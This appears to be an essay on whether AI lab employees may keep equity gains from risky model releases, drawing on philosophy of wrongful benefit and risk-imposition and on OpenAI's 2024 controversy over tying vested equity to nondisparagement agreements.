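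To test whether this is only because the money is an undeserved windfall, Parr compares two people who each have two eyes, at a time when others have none. One was born with both. The other was born with one, and her parents stole the second from a stranger. If surgeons could painlessly move an eye to a blind person but could afford only one operation, Parr thinks they should take it from the person with the stolen eye. The two possible recipients are equally blind, so he concludes that the theft makes the difference. He would give the proceeds of injustice to victims of injustice in general, and especially to those who have suffered most.

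On Parr's account, whether the office manager's gain is tainted depends on why the lab released the model. If its executives wanted to raise the share price before a listing, they intended their shareholders, including him, to profit. If they only wanted to keep up with a rival, his gain is a side effect, and Parr would treat it like any other good luck. It seems odd that the office manager should need to know the executives' motives to know whether he may keep the money. Goodin and Barry think the wrongdoer's intentions make no difference to what a beneficiary owes, and an example from Unterreiner supports them. A mobster leaves his profits in trust for his granddaughter, and his crooked lawyer steals them and buys a chalet. The mobster never intended the lawyer to benefit, so on Parr's account the lawyer's money is not tainted, though he has no better right to it than the granddaughter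 would have had.

### Must the victim and the beneficiary share a source?

Parr's embezzlement case raises the common-source problem, which Duus-Otterström discusses in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (2017). If someone is going to give up an unjust gain anyway, why should she favour the people who lost by the same wrong? His main example illustrates one of his two answers. Ada wants to humble Bob, so she steals $100 from him and gives it to Clare, the person he likes least. Somebody else has robbed David of $100. If Clare gives the money to David, Ada has still made Bob poorer, so Clare has to return the money to Bob to defeat Ada's whole plan.

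Duus-Otterström's other answer covers wrongs without such a plan. Suppose Adam loses a job to Sam because somebody paid a bribe, and Sam earns more in that job than he would have earned elsewhere. Adam never owned that extra income, but he would have had it without the bribe. If Sam passes it on to Adam, Duus-Otterström calls this "weak restitution". He doesn't claim that either reason is very strong, and he thinks other people's unmet basic needs easily outweigh both.

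Neither reason applies well to an AI lab that takes risks with other people's lives. Its executives don't plan to make the public worse off, so shareholders have no such plan to defeat by paying the public. Weak restitution doesn't apply either, because if the lab had been more careful, the public would have been safer but would not have had the money.

### Is it just luck?

Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, doubts that beneficiaries have any special duty that needs explaining. He favours luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of brute luck, meaning the outcome of risks they did not choose to take. An innocent beneficiary has had good brute luck and the victim has had bad brute luck, so luck egalitarians already think the beneficiary should help the victim.

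To separate the two views, Knight adds a bystander, who is as well off as the beneficiary because of natural talent, and an unfortunate person, who is as badly off as the victim because she was born with little talent. Under the beneficiary pays principle, the bystander owes the victim nothing. Suppose the beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from a wrong, and the victim and the unfortunate person each live on $10,000 a year. The principle would raise the victim to $20,000 and leave the unfortunate person at $10,000. Knight thinks it would be better for the victim and the unfortunate person to have $15,000 each.

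If Knight is right, singling out AI lab staff is a mistake. An engineer who made $10 million from her shares should help people who are badly off, and so should a singer who made $10 million because she was born with a lovely voice. But employees don't get their shares by brute luck alone. They choose to accept a risky form of pay, and luck egalitarians generally let people keep what they win from risks they chose. Knight considers a similar case, in which a woman courts a thief in the hope of presents, and says that her present is not a fair win because the thief never had a right to what he gave her. That is sensible, but it means the source of a gain matters again.

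Ordinary people seem to agree with the beneficiary pays principle about the unfortunate person. Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, cites a 2017 study by Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry as evidence that belief in the principle is common. They ran four experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Judging from the percentages they report, each experiment had roughly 40 to 50 participants. Participants read about Walter, who has received $10,000 through an injustice in which he had no part and whose culprits have vanished. They then divided the money between Walter, the victim of that injustice and one or more other people who were equally badly off. In the last two experiments, a third party had already compensated everyone who had lost out, and participants could also give money to that third party.

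| Experiment | Average to the victim | Average to the others who were badly off | Gave this victim the most | Did not favour this victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Victim and an unlucky person | $4,591 | $2,384 | 64% | 28% |
| 2. Victim and the victim of another injustice | $4,902 | $2,299 | 71% | 29% |
| 3. Both kinds of victim and an unlucky person, all fully compensated | $3,155 | $1,533 to the other victim, $1,486 to the unlucky person | 50% | 48% |
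| 4. The same, compensated until they did not mind what had happened | $3,038 | $1,643 to the other victim, $1,174 to the unlucky person | 32% | 51% |

The first two results fit poorly with the views of Knight and Parr, who both deny that this particular victim has a special claim. Participants were more divided once the victim had been fully compensated, and the differences between the two groups in the last two experiments were not statistically significant. Many participants then seemed to think that Walter should give up the money without favouring the victim, which is closer to Goodin and Barry's view.

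However, in the story, Walter did not need the money and believed he should give some of it away. So the experiments show who people think should get the money, but are poor evidence about whether Walter owes it to anyone. None of them included Knight's bystander, so they don't show whether people expect more from Walter than from someone equally lucky. Walter also did no work for his $10,000, unlike AI lab employees, who receive equity as pay for their work.

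### Looking for a justification

Lindstad is inclined to accept the principle, but he argues that three leading attempts to justify it fail. He thinks the plausible part of each argument applies to everyone who could help the victim, and the part that singles out beneficiaries is implausible.

Butt says that people who sincerely condemn a wrong must be willing to undo its effects. But a rich stranger who condemns the wrong has the same reason to help. To single out beneficiaries, Butt has to say that people who regret a wrong should try to make the world more like one in which it never happened. Lindstad replies that a woman conceived through rape can condemn the rape without having to regret that she exists.

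Barry and Wiens argue that people who keep what they gained from a wrong may be sustaining that wrong. Lindstad accepts this where giving up the gain could correct the wrong, as when a man who got a job unfairly can have the company interview both candidates again. If the company can't do that, he sustains the harm only in the same sense as anyone else who could compensate the other candidate but doesn't.

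Lindstad objects to Parr that the parents in the eye case did wrong by stealing an eye, but not by wanting to give their child a second one. Undoing the good part of their plan doesn't give the stranger her eye back. He also imagines a mother who steals an eye for no reason and only later gives it to her child. Parr's view apparently implies that there is less reason to move that eye than one stolen for the child, which is hard to believe.

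According to Aarhus University's summary, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the four best explanations of a duty not to benefit from injustice also imply that victims have a duty not to decline repayment. If a beneficiary undermines her condemnation of a wrong by keeping the gain, a victim who turns down the money undermines his own condemnation too. Yet nobody thinks victims have to accept it. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that we must either reject the duty not to benefit or find a new explanation for it. This is a serious problem for Butt's argument from consistency, but it seems less serious for Goodin and Barry, because the beneficiary can still give the money to somebody else if the victim refuses it.

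Lindstad's objections don't apply when someone holds the victim's own property, since everyone agrees that she should return it. The less a case resembles stolen property, the more the principle rests on intuition alone, and lab shares resemble it very little. The office manager may well feel uncomfortable about his gain, and that may be to his credit, but nobody has yet made a convincing argument that he must give it up.

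### What a shareholder would owe

If the principle is sound, though, the office manager would have to give up only what the release added to the value of his shares. If they were worth $500,000 before the release and $1 million after it, that would be at most $500,000, and less if they would have gone up anyway. He could not keep part of this gain just because thousands of other shareholders had gained too. Goodin and Barry reject that excuse in the case of the ten bribes.

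The office manager might also be unsure whether his gain is wrongful. Goodin and Barry suggest that someone who sees a 30 percent chance that a $100,000 benefit came from a bribe could give up $30,000, though they add that a person who prefers to err on the side of justice would give up all of it. By the same arithmetic, the office manager would give up $200,000 if he saw a 40 percent chance that the release was wrong. But the doubt in their example is about a fact, whether a father paid a bribe. People who argue about AI labs often agree on the facts and disagree about whether the conduct is wrong, and it isn't obvious that moral doubt should reduce the amount someone gives up in the same way.

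The sum is much larger if the wrong is the lab's whole business rather than a single release. Duus-Otterström notes two ways to measure a benefit. One compares what people have with what they would otherwise have had, and the other counts everything they received through the wrong. An engineer who made $5 million at a lab and would have made $2 million at an ordinary software company has gained $3 million on the first measure and $5 million on the second.

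Whether ordinary salary is tainted also depends on how we measure the gain. If we count everything an employee received through the wrong, all the wages of a cook in the lab's canteen are tainted, which few people would accept. It is more sensible to compare her wages with what she could earn elsewhere. If a bank would pay her the same, she has gained nothing and has nothing to give up. But a salary can still be tainted by this measure. A researcher who earns $1.5 million in cash and could earn $400,000 elsewhere gains $1.1 million a year from working at the lab, just as she would if it paid her in shares of the same value.

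Employees can reply that they worked for their money. Goodin and Barry accept that people ordinarily deserve to keep what they earn through their own efforts, and that it can be hard to separate those earnings from a wrongful gain. The man with the Harvard degree can say that he studied hard. But the engineer's efforts went into building the model, so if building it was wrong, those efforts don't justify keeping the money. The law also protects some people who spend a mistaken payment before they learn of the mistake, if returning it would leave them very badly off. An early employee who sold shares and bought a house before she had any reason for doubt could make a similar argument.

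It is harder to say who should get the money. If everyone the lab put at risk counts as a victim, dividing the office manager's $500,000 among everyone alive would give each person less than a hundredth of a cent. Goodin and Barry would still have him give it up. Their idea of protecting the admissions office suggests spending it on preventing similar wrongs. On Parr's view, it should go to people badly hurt by injustice, whether or not AI was involved.

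### People who chose the job

Butt, Goodin and Barry set out to explain what innocent beneficiaries owe. Butt's examples only work if the beneficiary has done nothing wrong when the gain arrives, and Goodin and Barry deliberately exclude anyone who helped to commit the wrong. If releasing a dangerous model was wrong, an engineer who knowingly built it owes a debt because she contributed, and Goodin and Barry think contributors should pay before innocent beneficiaries do. Her debt isn't limited to what she gained, so if her share of the damage exceeds her earnings, giving them up won't settle it. The idea of tainted money adds little to the case against her.

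Choosing the job also gives her a partial defence, because she may have accepted $200,000 less in salary to get her shares, whereas the neighbour gave nothing for his peacock. In effect she would have paid for the shares, so it would be unfair to treat their whole value as a windfall. The lost salary wouldn't cancel a debt for what she did at work, but it would reduce her gain.

The theory fits people much better if they had no part in the wrong, such as someone who inherits lab shares or an office manager who left before it began. But Goodin and Barry think beneficiaries should take reasonable steps to find out whether a gain came from wrongdoing, so the office manager can't stay innocent by refusing to read the news about his old employer. Once he knows what the lab did and is free to sell, he becomes a voluntary beneficiary of any further rise in the share price that the wrong causes.

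## Is it wrong to profit from a risk before anyone has been harmed?

Most philosophers who write about wrongful benefit start from an injustice that already has victims. For example, a man learns that a bribe got him into Harvard after another applicant has lost out. AI lab employees' shares gain value now, but the catastrophe their labs risk may never happen. If it doesn't, there will be no victims to compensate, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to compensate them. Anyone who objects to the employees' gains now therefore has to identify a wrong that already exists.

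### Can a risk wrong people who come to no harm?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer deciding whether to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. She doesn't reinforce it, and the load crosses safely. Hardly anyone believes she did nothing wrong, though that would follow if only actual results mattered.

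The same seems true when a danger turns out never to have existed. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. We now know that it could not have happened, but the people in charge did not know that at the time. Similarly, AI may turn out to have been easy to control, but that would not show that the labs were right to go ahead before they knew.

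It is harder to say when imposing a risk on someone wrongs them. If everyone had a right against even the smallest chance of being killed, nobody would be allowed to drive through a town. One solution is to count only risks above some cut-off, but this seems arbitrary. Robert Nozick, who raised the problem in 1974, pointed out that people who think stealing a penny violates someone's rights don't set a minimum size for thefts. Another solution is to allow risks but require compensation whenever someone imposes one. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) argues that both solutions have serious practical problems.

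Requiring consent from everyone at risk doesn't solve the problem either. Any resident could then veto every car in town, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out. Häggström accepts this but still thinks the labs need democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In 2025, he saw no sign of that.

### Fair exchanges of risk

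Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and tries out a series of rules for when something else can override it. The first allows a risk if it brings a greater benefit to anybody, which would let a factory poison its neighbours as long as its customers gained enough. The second allows a risk only if the person who bears it gains more than she risks, which would ban nearly all traffic. The third lets people exchange similar risks, as drivers do when they share a road.

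Modern life also involves exchanges of different risks. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while its customers live near another factory that makes something you do use. The fourth rule therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. But this would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's fifth rule therefore adds that the system must be equitable. (The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* discusses the same criterion for experiments that can make viruses more dangerous.)

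Supporters of the labs can argue that AI passes the fourth rule, since it may cure diseases and make goods cheaper for everyone, but it is much less likely to pass the fifth. Hermansson and Hansson sort the people involved in any risk into those who bear it, those who benefit and those who decide. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* lists their questions about these groups, including whether the people at risk benefit, how much say they have and whether they can get all the relevant information. One person can belong to more than one group, and *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) includes a separate step for finding ethically problematic combinations. A lab employee belongs to all three groups, though her say may be small. A farmer in Bolivia who has never used a chatbot would die in the same catastrophe, but he owns no shares,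 has no say and knows only what the labs publish.

If the wrong is that some people bear the risk without the reward, then the employee's gain is part of the wrong and not just a result of it. Suppose a lab gave half its shares to the people it puts at risk. They would be in as much danger as before, but the lab would be treating them less unfairly. This gives the critic a better reply to an engineer who says that giving up her shares would protect nobody. Giving them up could still reduce the unfairness, but only if the money went to those people and not back to the lab.

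Shareholders don't usually profit from the danger itself. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, points out that people who impose a risk are normally pursuing something good that has danger as a side effect, and that we should ask whether they could get it more safely. She thinks, for example, that a policy that saves money on safety and so makes a risk far higher than necessary wrongs everyone it puts at risk, including those who are never harmed. If a lab skipped a month of tests to beat a rival and its shares rose as a result, its shareholders would profit directly from the extra danger to other people.

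### "We would die too"

Employees can reply that they share the risk, because they and their families would die in the same catastrophe.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver would die too, but that doesn't entitle him to jump without asking his passengers. Now suppose he jumps without asking because somebody has promised him $1,000 for arriving on time. If they all survive, his passengers can fairly complain that they shared the danger but not the $1,000.

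The reply makes more sense as a point about incentives, because someone who would die in a catastrophe has a strong reason to prevent one. The strength of that reason depends on what she would lose by preventing it. Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and has to advise her lab whether to release a new model or pause. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that staff equity would probably lose value if a lab stopped building and releasing models, so suppose a pause would cut the value of her shares by 30 percent, to $7 million. She values her life at $10 million. She thinks a release has a probability *p* of killing everyone and a pause has none.

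If the release goes well, she has $10 million. If it goes badly, her shares are worthless and she loses her life, which she counts as minus $10 million. In millions of dollars, her two options are worth:

*release = 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p*

*pause = 7*

Releasing is worth more to her than pausing unless *p*, the chance that the release kills everyone, exceeds 15 percent. At 10 percent, releasing is worth $8 million to her and pausing is worth $7 million, so out of self-interest alone she would accept that chance of everyone's death, including her own.

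One employee seldom decides on a release alone, but that doesn't change the level of risk at which she breaks even. If her advice makes a release more likely by one in 1,000, we multiply the payoffs of both options by 0.001. At a 10 percent risk, she then gains only $1,000 on average by recommending release, but she still breaks even at 15 percent. Her small influence does leave more room for other motives, because it is easier to follow her conscience if that costs her $1,000 instead of $1 million.

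The threshold is what she would lose by pausing, divided by the combined value of her shares and her life. With $1 million in shares, she would favour release only up to a 2.7 percent risk, but with $100 million she would favour it up to 27 percent. If employees all value their lives equally, fear of death restrains the biggest shareholders least. A person with no shares, who values her life at $10 million and would gain $10,000 from the release, should want a pause once the risk exceeds about 0.1 percent. Between 0.1 and 15 percent, self-interest would lead the shareholder to favour release and the person without shares to favour a pause, even though both face the same danger.

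Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent. The employee's threshold falls within that range, but the range isn't an estimate for any single release. A 25 percent risk spread evenly over 30 releases is about 1 percent each time. At that level, each release is worth $9.8 million to her, so she would favour all 30. Häggström gives a similar warning about the "Faust parameter," the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept for the sake of advanced AI, which Aaronson puts at 2 percent for himself. If labs accepted that much risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

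A pause may not be safe either, if rivals go ahead. Suppose it would still leave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The pause is then worth only $5.3 million to her, and she favours release as long as its total risk is below 23.5 percent.

### The limits of pricing a life

The 15 percent figure is only a rough estimate. Someone who wants $10,000 to accept a one-in-1,000 chance of death is valuing her life at $10 million, but she wouldn't necessarily accept certain death for $10 million, since she couldn't spend it. A price based on small risks probably makes people look more willing to take large ones than they are.

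Extra money also matters less to people who already have a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who values a 50 percent chance of winning €100 at only €30. If the last $3 million is worth half its face value to our employee, her threshold falls to about 8 percent.

The example also leaves out everyone else she cares about. If she values the lives of her partner and two children at $10 million each, the original threshold of 15 percent falls to 6 percent. Even if she has no family and values each stranger's life at one cent, presumably less than real employees do, 8 billion strangers add up to $80 million, and she should want a pause once the risk exceeds 3 percent.

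Averages are a poor guide to a gamble that nobody can repeat. Hansson accepts them for seat belts, where a law that cuts expected deaths from 400 to 300 a year will almost certainly save about 100 people. The risk of nuclear war isn't spread over many separate events that would average out like this. The amount of money people would accept to face a danger is also a bad measure of what they deserve. A poor man may accept much less than a rich one, but that doesn't make killing him less bad.

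The example shows that someone can share a danger, know how large it is, and still have a financial reason to take the risk. It doesn't show how real employees decide; we would need evidence to know that.

### Selling before the risk has passed

Suppose the employee sells all her shares for $10 million the day before the lab decides whether to release the model or pause. If she survives, she will have the same money either way, so any chance of catastrophe is now a reason for her to prefer a pause. The sale clearly improves her incentives, but it doesn't help the people at risk.

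Selling her shares also secures her gain while the people at risk are still in danger. Investors pay for the profits they expect from future models, so part of her $10 million comes from risks the lab hasn't taken yet. The chance of extinction has little effect on the price she gets, because government bonds would be just as useless to a buyer if everyone died. He therefore cares mainly about what the shares will be worth if people survive.

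Selling her shares also protects her money from smaller disasters. If someone later uses the lab's model to help start an epidemic that kills a million people, the shares will probably collapse, and the buyer will take the loss instead of her.

### What could she owe people who are only at risk?

Suppose people living under flight paths each have a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by falling debris, and $500,000 would fully compensate anyone it injured. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, compares paying everyone 50 cents in advance with paying $500,000 to each person who is hit. Both have the same expected value for each resident. But if debris takes off a farmer's arm, it would be callous to tell him that the 50 cents had already compensated him. Endörfer concludes that we mainly owe compensation to the people who suffer the harm, much as an insurance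 policy would pay them.

Insurance couldn't compensate anyone after extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. A company could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At the value the employee places on her own life, a 10 percent chance of death would cost $1 million per person, or $8,000 trillion for everyone alive, which is more than 5,000 times what Anthropic was worth when it listed. A one-in-a-million chance would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion in all, which a company of that size might be able to afford.

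Even a lab that could afford to compensate people for harm would not be entitled to put them at risk. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aims at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger, having promised full compensation if it fires. That is obviously wrong, however generous the payment. Nozick proposed that people may impose a risk if they commit to compensating anyone it harms. Hayenhjelm rejects this. She thinks compensation rights a wrong only when it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the wrong, and nobody can sincerely express these about something they are about to do. She does think payments can share a burden more fairly once people have agreed to it, as when a country that has chosen nuclear power compensates those who live beside the plant. The public has made no such agreement with the AI labs.

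Money held in reserve makes most sense for disasters that leave survivors. An employee who sold $10 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion owned 1/150,000 of it. If the company's models later did $1 trillion of damage and the owners split the bill in proportion to their holdings, her part would be about $6.7 million. No law is likely to make her pay that, but the figure suggests how large a serious reserve would be. She shouldn't keep the reserve in the lab's shares, which would probably collapse just when the victims needed the money. She would also have to decide in advance when she could spend it, because the danger may have no clear end.

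An employee can help with the risk of extinction only by making it less likely. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm too great for anyone to realistically repair. If that is right, people at risk have a claim to precautions before they have a claim to money, and the employee can press for those precautions at work. She may also have to choose between spending her gains on prevention now and saving them for future victims. She has less reason to save them if she thinks most of the danger is extinction.

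## What happened when OpenAI tied vested equity to silence?

An employee who thinks her lab is taking too much risk can press for precautions while she works there. After she leaves, her main remaining option is to tell other people. For about five years, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' vested equity unless they signed a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Some of them thought AI could kill everyone, but they had to stay quiet about it to be sure of keeping the equity they had already earned.

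### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. By 2024 he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. According to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, he urged Sam Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and thought little changed afterwards. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the standard exit papers.

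Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, he put it at roughly 85 percent of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with about $300,000. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be able to criticise it later. After refusing to sign the nondisparagement agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality promises he had made when he joined. Those promises protect a company's secrets, while a nondisparagement agreement also bars criticism based on public information.

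### The exit papers

On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources inside the company thought this was a new policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

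Altman apologised the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, which employees have already earned, and admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote.

On 22 May, Vox published a second story by Piper, along with some of the documents. In one letter, OpenAI told departing employees they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman's signature appeared three times on the incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity, dated 10 April 2023. Under those papers, departing employees who didn't sign a release within 60 days would lose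 their vested equity. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and it had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees only seven days to sign. One asked for another week to review the papers, but a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity," and that the company was "just doing things by the book." Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual." Most departing employees gave in. When one hired a lawyer and still refused to sign, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers, which meant he would still own his units but might have no way to sell them.

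### What OpenAI did and what its executives knew

OpenAI has consistently said that it never took back anyone's vested equity, and neither Vox nor CNBC reported a case in which it had. This is only partly reassuring, because if the threat of losing equity led nearly everyone to sign, OpenAI had hardly anyone to punish. It could also have left a critic's equity intact while excluding them from every share sale.

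What Altman knew is harder to establish. Kwon told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story broke, although his own name was on a letter that stated it explicitly. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. Altman signed those papers, which proves that he approved them but not that he read them closely, since chief executives sign many long documents.

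Todor Markov, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic, claimed in an April 2025 declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how far he was involved (Fortune, 2025). The declaration supported a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov is one witness, and he works for a competitor. But Altman's responsibility doesn't depend entirely on whether Markov is right, because Altman has admitted that he should have known, and Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity covers what people could and should have known.

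### The retreat

OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company released former staff from their nondisparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. It also promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, therefore no longer had to give up his equity.

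CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described rules for selling equity that favoured current employees. In at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million. Former employees who had joined competitors had to sell in separate transactions. OpenAI said the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, some of which it didn't want its rivals to see.

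Another clause allowed OpenAI to buy out former employees at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Employees had filed a tax form stating that their units had a fair market value of $0 when they received them, and some asked whether OpenAI could now take the units for nothing. The company said it had never required anyone to sell at that price.

OpenAI backed down on most of this later in June. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that it set the same sales limit for current and former staff, let people who worked for competitors take part in sales, and promised not to enforce the buyout clause. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. By that December, the rules had loosened enough that Fortune raised the possibility that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could sell any OpenAI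 shares he still had.

### Appeals to the public and to regulators

On 4 June, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including four current employees who signed anonymously. The other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit." They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets.

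Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. OpenAI replied that its employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

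Other whistleblowers alleged to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, The Washington Post (2024) reported in July. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The complaint therefore concerned a narrower freedom than the one Kokotajlo wanted. The SEC would not confirm receiving a complaint, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

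Senator Chuck Grassley took up the whistleblowers' case in a letter to Altman (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language from its agreements, how many requests it had received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had granted them.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used nondisparagement agreements too. In the summer of 2024, a critic who said he had private information claimed that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to disparage it or mention the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity.

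One of Anthropic's co-founders replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but it now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. The co-founder said Anthropic would not enforce existing agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns, and that people were free to say they had signed one, though some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this. A former employee objected that his had clearly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms, though Anthropic had since released him from it. The company then said it wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements.

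Severance is normally extra money, often a few weeks' or months' pay, and a leaver who turns it down keeps everything she has already earned. OpenAI offered its leavers only the equity they already had. This makes OpenAI's conduct worse than Anthropic's, because threatening to take away what someone has earned is worse than offering her extra money. OpenAI's leavers also generally have a better excuse for signing, since someone who might lose most of her savings can't refuse as easily as someone who would only miss out on three months' salary. The public is about as badly off in either case, because it hears no criticism and doesn't know that a company has paid for the silence.

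### When silence counts as a contribution

Merely holding vested shares contributes little or nothing to what a lab does. But a former employee who has to keep quiet to keep her shares is doing something for the lab. Barry and Wiens's idea that keeping a gain can sustain a wrong also fits her better than it fits most shareholders, because giving up her equity to speak could do some good. She could warn a journalist, a senator or someone about to accept a job at the lab. If the lab is doing wrong and outside criticism could help stop it, her silence helps the wrong continue.

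Signing the agreement is an act, not just the silence that most people keep when they leave a job. The departing employee promises to withhold criticism for the rest of her life, before she knows what the company will do or what she will think of it. Someone who keeps quiet without such a promise can change her mind if she learns that her old employer has released something dangerous.

How much her silence contributes depends on what she could have said. An office manager with no views about safety withholds very little. Kokotajlo, who was free to criticise, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it ran with OpenAI. He said he had heard that the board later found out and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft denied this and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Readers still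 can't be sure who is right, but because Kokotajlo spoke, regulators know what to ask about.

Lepora and Goodin would ask in what proportion of possible cases one former employee's silence would be decisive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten former employees know about a serious safety failure and regulators will act only if at least three come forward. If each of the other nine independently has a 20 percent chance of speaking, there is a 30 percent chance that exactly two will, which makes the tenth person's silence decisive. If all ten have signed agreements to stay silent and each of the others has a 1 percent chance of speaking, the tenth person's silence is decisive only about 0.3 percent of the time. So the more thoroughly a company silences its former staff, the less each person's silence seems to contribute to the harm, although the public is much worse informed. Kutz avoids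 this result because he doesn't excuse people for making little difference individually. But his test is whether they intended to do their part, and many people who left OpenAI presumably intended only to protect their savings.

Secrecy adds a further harm, because people who don't know that a company's former employees can't criticise it may take the lack of criticism as a sign that insiders are content. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI silenced hundreds of former employees and kept most others, including many current employees, from realising it. The title refers to a trick some companies used when the US government could order them to hand over client data and forbid them to mention it. They stated on their websites that they had never received such an order, and could take the statement down if they did. A former employee can do something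 similar by stating publicly that she has signed no secret agreement.

### Excuses for signing

Employees leaving OpenAI were under much less pressure than a bank teller at gunpoint, but more than an engineer who stays in her job only until her next shares vest. The engineer would only miss out on a gain, whereas they could lose something they had already earned. How far this pressure excuses them depends on how much money they could afford to lose. Someone whose units were her family's only savings has a much stronger excuse than someone who had already sold $10 million of stock in a tender offer. Kokotajlo showed that refusing was possible, but others might have been less financially secure than he was. When people on LessWrong suggested raising money for him, he said his family was doing fine.

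The seven-day deadline is a good excuse for signing a long legal document without understanding it. Two years later, the signer has had plenty of time to ask a lawyer whether the agreement would hold up in court, so the deadline does little to excuse her continued silence, though fear of losing the equity still may.

The secrecy of the agreements partly excuses the signers. Many of them could not have known about the agreement when they accepted their equity, so it is unfair to say they chose to be paid on those terms. They also had little way to learn that others objected. OpenAI told one of them that the threat to equity was "true for everyone," which may have made it seem normal. But each person who signed also promised to hide the agreement from the next recruit.

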